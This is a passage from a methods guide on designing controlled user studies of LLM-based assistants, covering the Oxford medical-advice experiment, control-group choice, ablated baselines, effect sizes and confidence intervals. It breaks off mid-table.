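# How to test whether an LLM-based assistant helps people: a guide to controlled user studies

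## What a user study of an assistant can show

In a controlled user study, researchers give all participants the same tasks, let some work with a tool and others with something else, and compare the results. When the tool is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT), the study measures whether people do a job better with the assistant than they would otherwise. In AI policy, such an experiment is usually called a "human uplift study". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this term a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* because some of these studies find no uplift.

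Most testing of LLMs involves no users. A developer runs the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and reports the share it gets right. The model receives each question whole and properly worded, and its answer counts as final. A person with a problem has to decide what to type, may leave out an important detail, and then has to judge whether the reply is good. The benchmark score doesn't measure how well people do any of this. Research on medical symptom checkers had a similar limitation. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work typically tested the people and the software separately.

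### The Oxford medical study

An experiment led from the University of Oxford showed how far the two measurements can diverge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine that they were ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios; in one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. For each, they said which level of care they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had in mind. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

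The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each got a chat window with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and did not know which. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a site they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

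| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on level of care and worse on conditions, where the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high.

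The transcripts show that participants left out information when describing their symptoms and often didn't use correct suggestions from the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7%, which shows that they were not good at picking the right suggestion out of several.

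The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first vague complaint and a description that a clinician can use. The paper points out that doctors close this gap by taking a history, whereas the Oxford participants had to come up with a usable description on their own.

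Tests without human participants would not have predicted well how people did with the models. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also had an LLM play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results in each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants.

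The 60-point gap on conditions may partly reflect longer answers from the models. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so a longer list had more chances of a match. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap is much smaller on level of care, where everyone gives exactly one answer. Data collection ran from August to October 2024, and later systems have long since overtaken all three models. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. The 34.5% is therefore not a sound estimate for an assistant of late 2026.

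The study also does not show that assistants generally fail to help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI did better, on average, than people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. People gained more where the AI alone outperformed the human alone, so a model's own score gives some information about its usefulness, but it is a poor substitute for measuring that usefulness directly.

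*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) shows that a model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. The study compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models, on 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The models' scores differed by 25 percentage points when they worked alone, but by less than 10 when they worked with users. Users introduced ambiguity that the benchmark's complete questions did not have, and they sometimes caught a model's mistakes, of which Llama made more. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), an analysis of the same two models, found that users improved on their own performance even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

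*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots for people about to see a doctor. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one had only minimal instructions, while the other led the user through a fixed series of steps. Of the users who answered the survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using the structured version and 57.0% after the minimal one. Because both chatbots used the same model, a model score could not have explained the difference.

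### An invented study and its vocabulary

In this invented example, a company has an assistant that answers questions about a long technical report and links each claim to the passage it came from, and the company wants to know whether the links help readers. It recruits 48 people, who first take a screening test worth 10 points. Then 24 use the full assistant and the other 24 use an ablated baseline, the same assistant with only the links removed. All 48 answer 12 four-option multiple-choice questions and complete 2 open-ended tasks, in which they write an answer that a rater scores.

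A *condition* is one of the set-ups that a study compares. The invented study has two conditions, the assistant with links and the assistant without them. The Oxford study had four.

A *confound* is a difference between conditions, other than the one under test, that could explain the result. If the company gave the links to the first 24 people who signed up, and early volunteers were keener readers, the group with links might score higher even if the links didn't help. The software can also introduce a confound, for instance if the version with links ran on a newer model.

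*Random assignment* means that chance alone decides who gets which condition. The company could shuffle 48 cards, 24 for each condition, and deal one to each participant. How keen people are then can't affect who gets the links.

The *mean* is the ordinary average. Suppose participants with links answer 8.0 of the 12 multiple-choice questions correctly on average, and participants without links answer 7.0.

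The *standard deviation* describes how widely scores spread around their mean. We compute it by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of scores, and taking the square root. In both invented groups, it is 2.0 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the participants with links score between 6 and 10.

An *effect size* expresses the difference between two means in units of that spread:

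$$d = \frac{8.0 - 7.0}{2.0} = 0.5$$

A one-point gain means more on a test where nearly everyone scores alike than on one where scores vary widely. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the scores accounts for this and lets researchers compare studies that used different tests. Vaccaro and colleagues report their results this way, with a slight correction for small samples. They found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

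A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that reflects how much the estimate could vary by chance. For the invented difference of one point, the usual 95% interval is

$$1.0 \pm 2.01 \times 2.0 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{24}} = 1.0 \pm 1.16$$

or roughly −0.2 to 2.2 points. (The factor 2.01 comes from a standard table for groups of this size.) The data fit a gain of two points, and they also fit no gain at all. For comparison, the interval around the 0.53 of Vaccaro and colleagues runs from 0.45 to 0.61, far from zero. The "95%" describes the procedure: if the company repeated its study many times with new participants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. It is tempting to read it as a 95% probability that the truth lies in this particular interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review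 of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

### The outcome that nobody observes

The company wants to know how the people who had the links would have done without them. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the standard formulation. Each person $u$ has two potential outcomes, $Y_t(u)$ under the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ under the control, and the effect on that person is the difference $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. An effect is always relative to an alternative, so the effect of the links must be defined by comparison with no links or with something else. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens for each person, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

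A user study can't measure an assistant's effect on a particular person without further assumptions, because it can't observe that person both with and without the assistant on the same occasion. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, treat this as a missing data problem and turn from individuals to the average effect in a population, as does Holland. If $Y_t$ is a person's outcome with the assistant and $Y_c$ is their outcome without it, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, $E(Y_t - Y_c) = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, and different people can supply the two averages on the right.

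Four invented participants are enough to see how this works. The table gives both of their outcomes, which no real study could.

| Participant | Score with links | Score without links | Effect of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mean | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The true average effect is one point. If participants choose for themselves, and the strong readers A and B take the links, the group with links averages 9.5 and the other group 5. The apparent effect is 4.5 points, nearly all of it due to who chose the links. If chance picks the two people who get the links, there are six possible pairs, with apparent effects of 4.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and −2.5. These average exactly one point, so random assignment does not bias the estimate in either direction. In this sense, one randomly chosen group can stand in for the unseen outcome of the other.

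Any single draw can still be badly off, as the −2.5 shows. Larger groups make this rarer, but 24 people per condition is not many. *Choosing and evaluating randomisation methods in clinical trials* notes that simple randomization can leave groups unbalanced, which is one reason for the company's screening test.

The argument holds only if one participant's score does not depend on what another participant received, and if the groups stay as chance made them. The first condition fails if people swap answers during a break. As for the second, 101 people in the Oxford study dropped out after starting the main part, but they were spread across the four groups with no apparent pattern. Tan and colleagues had more trouble keeping their groups intact. They randomized 5,960 people, most of whom never started, and then excluded many conversations, for example those with no health content. This left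 37% of the conversations in the minimal condition and 46% in the structured one, so the people who remained in the two conditions may differ for reasons other than chance.

### The decisions in order

The order of decisions in designing a user study matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, researchers can't work out how many participants they need until they know whether each person will use one version of the assistant or both.

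1. Choose what to compare the assistant with. The invented company compares it with itself minus the links. A comparison with a search engine would answer a different question.
2. Build the comparison version so that it differs in that one feature only.
3. Decide whether each participant uses one version or both. In the invented study each uses one.
4. Decide whom to admit, and use the screening scores to form two groups of similar ability.
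5. Write the tasks and the rules for scoring them.
6. Fix the number of participants and the analysis before collecting any data.
7. Run the sessions in the same way for everyone, and keep other AI tools out.
8. Work out what the difference means, and report it together with its uncertainty.

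## Choosing what to compare the assistant with

The choice of comparison can determine whether an assistant appears to help or harm people, as Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026). Similarly, a new drug may beat a placebo but do worse than the standard treatment. Tappin gives the example of Therabot, a mental health treatment chatbot whose users' symptoms improved over four weeks relative to those of people on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may itself make symptoms worse, and the trial had no group that saw a human therapist. In other experiments, people who used ChatGPT to read up on crime rates and vaccine safety formed more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but did no better than people who searched the web.

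Tappin argues that the right comparison depends on the study's goal. A study of how chatbots affect society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise be doing. A company deciding whether to keep a feature needs a different comparison.

### One assistant, five comparisons

Suppose the invented company had tested three more groups of 24 people, in addition to its groups with and without links, and had given the 12 multiple-choice questions directly to the assistant. All scores in the table are invented. The full version's mean is still 8.0, and the standard deviation is 2.0 in every group of people.

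| Comparison | Question it answers | Mean score | Gain with the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: people have only the report | Does the assistant help at all? | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Current tool: the report and a web search | Should readers switch from what they use now? | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| General chatbot: people upload the report to it | Is this assistant better than one that anyone can already get? | 8.0 | 0 |
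| Ablated baseline: the same assistant without links | Do the links help? | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| The assistant alone, without a reader | Do readers improve on the assistant's own answers? | 9.0 | −1.0 |

Against web search, the assistant looks very useful, with an effect size of 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.0. Against the general chatbot, it looks useless. The company's sales department could quote the first result and a competitor the second, and both would be reporting the data correctly. (With 24 people per group, the interval around the zero runs from about −1.2 to 1.2 points, so a modest advantage for either product remains possible.)

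The links raise the company's assistant's score by one point, which only brings it level with the general chatbot. A study that used only the ablated baseline would have shown that the links work, but not that the product as a whole is no better than the chatbot. In the last row, readers do worse than the assistant alone, which can happen when they reject correct answers.

### A baseline with its own form of help

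A baseline can be so poor that almost anything would beat it. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues tried to avoid such a baseline in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), which tested a way of helping people use an LLM in a spreadsheet. The user types a request in ordinary English, the Codex model turns it into Python code, and the software runs the code and puts the result in the sheet. Users never see the code, so they have trouble telling what went wrong or how to word the next request.

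The researchers' solution was a panel that translates the code back into numbered steps in plain English, which the user can edit and resubmit. In their illustration, a journalist asks for each astronaut's average mission length, and some cells come back empty. The panel shows that the software divided flight hours by the number of times "STS" occurs in the list of missions, which doesn't work for astronauts who flew only on missions without those letters in their names. The journalist changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one.

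Liu and colleagues could have tested this panel against the same software with no help for the user, but they decided that "this would have been a straw man comparison". Earlier research had already found that users without support struggle to recover from errors, and a small preliminary study of their own confirmed it. They therefore put a different panel in the same place. It asked users to do three things:

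- describe the task in steps, in their own words;
- state what the result should look like, for example a single value or a new column, and whether it should contain numbers or text;
- confirm that the request did not depend on background knowledge missing from the spreadsheet.

The two systems were otherwise the same, including the model and the display of results.

Twenty-four people took part, 12 with each panel. They had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks, and all of them completed every task. The group with the translated steps took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average, and the other group took 27 minutes 51 seconds. The 95% interval calculated from these figures runs from about 1.5 minutes faster to 11 minutes slower with the translated steps, so the study is weak evidence about speed. Participants were also thinking aloud, which affects timing, and the researchers draw no conclusion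 from the times. Ratings of usability and mental workload did not differ significantly either, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that their baseline was strong. The differences they report are qualitative. People with the translated steps reused them in later requests, understood better what the system could do and felt more in control.

The advantage of such a baseline is that a win against it means something. Had the translated steps led to clearly better results, nobody could have objected that any sensible advice would have done as well. The drawback is that the study no longer measures what happens when a feature is removed. Let $s$ be the average performance with the shared software and no panel, $g$ the improvement from the translated steps and $h$ the improvement from the guidance. If each panel simply adds its own improvement, the study measures

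$$(s + g) - (s + h) = g - h.$$

A difference near zero between the two panels could mean that both were very helpful or that both were useless. The researchers would have needed a third group with no panel to tell which. The guidance also changed the model's input, because the software added the user's description of the desired result to the request. Earlier work had found that such descriptions can improve the generated code, so the baseline may have improved the model's output as well as helping the user.

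The invented company could copy this design by replacing the links with a line of advice, such as "Check important claims in the report." It would learn whether links are better than advice, which is useful if it plans to offer one or the other, but not what readers lose when the links are removed.

### Two differences at once

The two spreadsheet systems at least ran on the same model. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), a forecasting experiment, gave its control group a weaker model that was also instructed not to help with the central part of the task.

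In November 2023, the researchers asked people to predict six quantities, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble at the end of December. They analyzed the answers of 991 participants in three groups. Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models. In one group, it had instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record of predictions. In the other, it had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions to give no forecasts. All three assistants looked the same on screen.

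Compared with the control group, prediction errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. But this doesn't show whether people benefited from the stronger model or from its willingness to give numbers, and Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their result combines the two. A table of the possible conditions shows the gap:

| | Gives forecasts | Gives no forecasts |
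|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Tested, in two variants | Not tested |
| DaVinci-003 | Not tested | Tested, as the control |

Let $Y_{S,F}$ be the average accuracy with the strong model giving forecasts, $Y_{S,0}$ the accuracy with the strong model giving none, and $Y_{W,0}$ the accuracy with the weak model giving none. Then

$$Y_{S,F} - Y_{W,0} = (Y_{S,F} - Y_{S,0}) + (Y_{S,0} - Y_{W,0}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of letting the strong model give forecasts, and the second is the effect of replacing the weak model with the strong one. The experiment measured only their sum. Adding a group that used GPT-4-Turbo with the control group's instructions would have separated the two effects.

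The biased assistant's results weakly suggest that talking through a problem in numbers may help even when the numbers are poor. When the researchers asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo for direct forecasts, the biased version was further from the truth on all six questions, yet the people who used it did just as well as those who used the superforecasting version. However, this pattern depends on a single question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without it, the average error (in standardized units) was 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.47 with the biased one and 0.67 in the control group, so people did do better with the more accurate assistant. The researchers decided to leave out the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data.

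Schoenegger and colleagues had two reasons for not using a no-AI control. The first was that people with no assistant to consult might rush through the questions, so a difference in effort could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. This concern is valid, and giving everyone a chat window addresses it. The second was that DaVinci-003 was about as good as the free chatbots already available, and so gave people no significant advantage over working alone. Only a group without AI could have tested that assumption. The researchers concede that their data can't rule out that the assistants made people perform worse than they would have alone, although they think this unlikely.

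### Testing several versions together

More groups can separate effects that a two-group study mixes together. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, used five. They asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to think of new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. One group worked without an LLM, and the other four used GPT-4.1 in different forms:

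- a plain chatbot with no special instructions;
- a version that rewrote the participant's idea;
- a version that suggested alternatives and improvements;
- a version that offered analogies and then asked questions about the idea.

Four people with experience in a car manufacturer's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness. In a second experiment, 640 people came up with products for university students, and students rated the ideas. The table gives the difference in idea quality from the group without an LLM, as an effect size.

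| Version of GPT-4.1 | Car features | Student products |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the idea | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Asks questions | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Makes suggestions | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Researchers who tested only the plain chatbot against no LLM would have concluded that GPT-4.1 doesn't help people with this kind of work, but if they had tested only the rewriting version, which used the same model, they would have found a gain of half a standard deviation.

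The extra groups also showed a trade-off. The rewriting version produced good ideas that resembled one another. In the first experiment, ideas from the question version were more varied (d = 0.76), and participants felt more strongly that the ideas were their own (d = 0.57). However, the question version took more mental effort to use.

A study that compares many versions of an assistant can still contain confounds. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, only the rewriting version limited the participant's initial idea to ten words. It also worked in a single step, while the question and suggestion versions had two phases. In the second experiment, they limited everyone's initial idea to 15 words and added a rewriting version with several steps. That version also did better than working without an LLM, by 0.39 standard deviations, so the benefit of rewriting did not depend on the single-step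 format.

Such designs need many participants. Each additional comparison also increases the risk that at least one apparent effect is due to chance. Maier and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. They calculated that they needed about 78 people per group and aimed for 100. If the invented company divided its 48 participants among five conditions, each group would have nine or ten people, and the interval around a difference between two groups would be about ±1.9 points, compared with ±1.2 for two conditions. Three groups of 16 would give about ±1.4, before any correction for multiple comparisons. With so few people, the company is better off with two conditions.

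### The model working alone

Testing the model without a user costs little and needs no extra participants. In the Oxford medical study, this comparison showed how much better the model performed alone than when people used it. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result.

The set-up is close to the invented example. The researchers gave 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. The screen showed the manual on one side and an assistant on the other. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the document for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which writes an answer from them. The assistant also displayed those passages. Each participant's assistant used one of three Llama models, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns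 in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

The researchers also put the original questions to each model alone, with and without retrieval from the manual. Without retrieval, the models mostly failed, which showed that they had not memorized the answers. With retrieval they did better, but people using the assistant outperformed the models alone at all three sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one when they worked alone, but Froma and colleagues found no significant difference between the people who used them.

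Participants usually pasted the question into the chat, and when that failed, they split it up or added context. They could also read the manual. They answered 66% of the questions with the assistant alone, 25% with both the assistant and the manual, and 7% with the manual alone. The model working alone got only one attempt at each question. Some of the human advantage may therefore have come from repeated attempts, which software could also make. Froma and colleagues propose testing this with several small models that query one another.

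No group in the experiment used the manual without the assistant. The experiment therefore shows that people improved on the assistant's answers, but not whether the assistant improved on what people could have found by themselves. The size of the manual makes a benefit plausible, at least in time saved, but the experiment did not measure it. The model alone is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to automate a task completely, but researchers who want to learn whether an assistant helps its users need a group of people without it.

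### Control groups without AI

"Without AI" has become hard to define. Paskov and colleagues discussed this problem in July and August 2025 with 16 people, out of 53 they had approached, who had run or were running experiments on how LLMs affect human performance. The interviews covered 16 experiments, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six were about biology or biological risks, and others covered areas such as programming, cybersecurity and medicine. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company and 14 were at institutions in the United States, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of US-based researchers outside the industry.

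The interviewees described very different control groups. Some groups had only basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others could consult human experts or use alternative software. An LLM joins a collection of tools that people already use, some of which contain AI, whereas a drug often replaces one earlier treatment. One interviewee said that the benefit measured in studies of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, is "always relative to something", because programmers already had editors that completed their code.

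The same confusion can affect safety policy. AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires extra precautions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many of these thresholds refer to an increase in what people can do but don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI.

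Researchers can create a no-AI control group by taking AI away. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students three programming tasks and either ChatGPT or a conventional web search without generative AI. Among the 55 students analysed, those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for those with web search. But on questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%, and the gap was about the same two days later. A comparison of two chatbots could have missed this loss, since both groups might have remembered equally little. However, the researchers describe generative AI as part of students' routine, so the control group worked in a way that many students no longer do. The 20-point gain on the tasks therefore doesn't predict what a university would see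 if it offered ChatGPT to students who already use something similar.

The best argument for a no-AI control is that it can detect harm. If two versions of an assistant both mislead people, comparing them shows only which one misleads them less. A no-AI control also gives a more stable reference point over time. When each new assistant is compared with the tools available at the time, which keep improving, a series of small gains can hide a large overall change. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. It matters most in research on misuse, where the total increase in what people can do may be more important than the latest one.

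However, a no-AI control often represents a situation hardly anyone is in. It makes the assistant look good by comparing it with a weak alternative, and it can't show which part of the assistant caused a gain. It is also difficult to maintain, because participants may secretly use AI, refuse to work without it, or try less hard when they learn they are in the control group.

A no-AI control is worth the effort when the decision is whether people should use AI for a task at all, or when there is reason to suspect that AI harms them. When people will use some AI tool anyway, the tool they use now is the better comparison. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion that researchers describe exactly which tools and working methods the assistant would replace, and choose a control that fits the decision the results will inform.

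The hypothetical company already sells its assistant and has to decide whether to keep paying for the links. It therefore chooses the ablated baseline, which is the same assistant without the links. How well its readers would manage without AI doesn't affect that decision. If the company were deciding whether to keep the product at all, it would have to compare the assistant with the general chatbot its customers could use instead.

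## Building the ablated baseline

To build its baseline, the invented company has to remove the links from its assistant and leave everything else unchanged. Machine learning researchers call this an ablation. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a paper on improving AI agents, measures a component's contribution in the standard way, as the score of the full system minus the score of the same system without that component.

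Comparing the full assistant with the ablated baseline isolates the component's effect only if the two systems are otherwise identical. This is hard to arrange with an LLM-based assistant because a feature usually leaves traces in several places, and a small change to the model's instructions can alter the whole answer.

### Finding everything the feature touches

The procedure has four steps.

1. Name the feature in one sentence, from the user's point of view. For the company: "The reader can click on a claim and see the passage it came from."
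2. List every place where the feature appears.
3. Remove it from all of them.
4. Compare the two versions line by line, including prompts, settings and screens. Each remaining difference must belong to the feature or have a reason that the researchers can write down.

Mistakes mostly happen in the second step. *RouteAlign* (2026) describes software that picks an LLM service for each request on the basis of many numerical features. To remove a single kind of evidence, known as local quality, its developers had to delete six of these features, four of which compared the candidate services with one another. They also recorded which derived features survived when they deleted only one input. An assistant can have similar leftovers, as this list for the invented company shows. (The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question.)

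| Place | Full version | Ablated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Asks for a passage number after each claim | Has no such instruction |
| Retrieved text | Passages carry numbers | The same passages, without numbers |
| Output format | Software turns the numbers into links | Software shows plain text |
| Earlier answers in the conversation | Contain passage numbers | Contain none |
| Interface | A click opens the report at the passage | The reader opens the same report by hand |
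| Tutorial | Shows how to follow a link | Shows how to search the report |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. If the report opens in a side panel and the developers remove the panel along with the links, readers lose convenient access to the report too. A tutorial that teaches people to follow links also reminds them that the assistant can be wrong, so the baseline's tutorial should be about as long and give the same warning.

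### Matching the settings

Everything that isn't part of the feature has to match:

- the exact model version, and the company that hosts it;
- the rest of the system prompt;
- the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word;
- the context, meaning the retrieved passages and the part of the conversation that the model receives;
- tools, such as web search;
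- the maximum length of an answer;
- response speed;
- layout and help text.

The spreadsheet study by Liu and colleagues addressed several of these at once, because both systems used the same code to generate and display results.

Both versions should run on the same host, because the same model can behave differently elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply. The length limit should be high enough that neither version reaches it, since passage numbers count toward it. Temperature is not always adjustable. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value, in which case researchers can only make sure that both versions use the same model.

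*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tested a system that adapts each answer to how much the user knows about the topic. Forty participants used a chatbot to research questions in chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own knowledge, from novice to expert, before sending each of 1,270 queries. They then saw two answers side by side. For one, the model had instructions describing the user's level and how to write for it. For the baseline, it didn't have this information. Both answers came from the same model, with the same temperature (1.0) and the same limit of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

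The researchers also hid which answer was adapted. They placed it on the left or right at random and instructed the model never to mention the user's expertise, because a remark about beginners would have identified it. On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 3.71 out of 5 for the baseline and 4.36 for the adapted answers.

Using the same settings can only partly control for verbosity, although Park and colleagues describe it as a control. Instructions to explain things simply and concretely can make answers longer at any temperature, and a token limit only cuts off the longest ones. The adapted version also had several paragraphs of advice on good explanations, which may have helped whether or not the level was right. Giving the baseline the same instructions with a randomly chosen level would have tested this.

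### Response speed

Response speed deserves separate treatment because it changes how people judge identical work. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the United States a chat window with GPT-4o. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. Half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did tasks that called for advice.

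People who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20 seconds. They also rated the answers less useful than people who waited 9 seconds (6.19 against 6.44). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The differences in ratings are modest, about 0.3 standard deviations for thoughtfulness, and speed made no significant difference to trust, mental workload or the number of prompts. The researchers did not score the finished work, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a large effect on test results. But if a study has people rate how good an assistant is, a slower version might get higher ratings partly because of the delay.

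The full version of the invented assistant is probably slower because the software must match each claim to a passage before showing the links. The company can give everyone the same delay, using the method of the latency experiment, in which the server held back the answer until the set time had passed and then released it at 25 tokens per second. The delay must be long enough that the server nearly always has the answer ready in time. The researchers in that experiment excluded 63 people whose typical waits were more than 20% over their target, and such exclusions can undo the benefit of random assignment.

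Both versions also need the same class of service, since OpenAI sells faster processing of the same models, up to 14 times the standard speed in one case. If the links make the real product noticeably slower, the company should measure the effect of that delay separately, because a study in which both versions run at the same speed can't measure it.

### When the feature is part of the prompt

The feature in ExPerT consists of instructions to the model, so the two prompts could not be identical. The links pose a milder form of this problem. Suppose that the full version's system prompt contains these lines:

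1. Answer questions about the report.
2. Use only the passages supplied.
3. After each claim, give the number of the passage that supports it.
4. Leave out any claim that no passage supports.
5. If the passages do not contain the answer, tell the reader.

If the baseline keeps line 3, the model will still write numbers that link to nothing. The software could delete them before the reader sees the answer. Both groups would then read answers written under the same instructions, and only the display would differ, which makes this the cleanest way to test whether clickable links help. However, having to name a passage for every claim may also make the model more careful, and both groups would get that benefit. The company would presumably drop line 3 if it abandoned the links, so this comparison could understate what readers would lose. In a case like ExPerT, the answer contains nothing to delete.

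If line 3 has to go, there are three ways to deal with the gap.

The simplest is to delete only the relevant lines. The difference between the versions stays small, and anyone can check it. The difficulty lies in deciding which lines are relevant. Line 4 looks like part of the link feature, since a claim without a passage can't have a link, but it also discourages the model from making things up. A developer who deletes both lines has built a baseline that is worse for a reason unrelated to links. Imagine that readers score 8.0 with the full version, 7.0 without line 3, and 6.2 without lines 3 and 4. Comparing the full version with the damaged baseline gives

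$$8.0 - 6.2 = (8.0 - 7.0) + (7.0 - 6.2) = 1.0 + 0.8.$$

The measured gain of 1.8 points is almost twice the true gain from the links, because it also includes the damage to the baseline. The people who built a feature have little incentive to look for such damage.

Another remedy is to replace line 3 with neutral text of about the same length, such as "After each claim, start a new sentence before making the next one." This keeps the prompt's length and the position of the other lines about the same, in case either affects the model. But the replacement is also an instruction, and it might make the answers choppy. Neutral text is more useful when the feature takes up much of the prompt, as in ExPerT, than when the feature is a single line.

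The third option is to put equal effort into both prompts. Developers may have spent weeks tuning the full prompt with the links in place, so the version left after deleting them was never tuned to work without them. *RouteAlign* addresses a similar problem in a statistical model by refitting the model after each removal, so that the remaining features can partly make up for the missing one. The measured loss is then what the feature adds beyond the remaining ones. For prompts, equal effort could mean that the same person revises each version the same number of times and tests both on the same practice questions. Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026), in *Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, ask researchers to describe how they refined their prompts, and in an ablation that description should also cover the baseline.

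Tuning both prompts equally may leave them differing in many lines. The study then compares the best assistant with links against the best one without links. That is a fair basis for a business decision, but it no longer isolates the effect of line 3.

It makes sense for the invented company to start by deleting only line 3. If a test then shows that the baseline has become worse at something unrelated to links, the company should put equal effort into revising both prompts.

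### A check before anyone arrives

This test needs no participants. Felix Navarro and colleagues recommend a small technical evaluation outside the user study and suggest that 30 to 100 representative inputs could be enough. The company writes 60 sample questions about the report, keeps them out of prompt tuning, and runs both versions on them.

Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. One workable method comes from *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026), in which five raters scored twelve outputs from different set-ups under randomized labels and only a coordinator held the key. The company also has to remove the links before marking, since they would reveal the version.

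The invented results are:

| | Full version | Ablated baseline |
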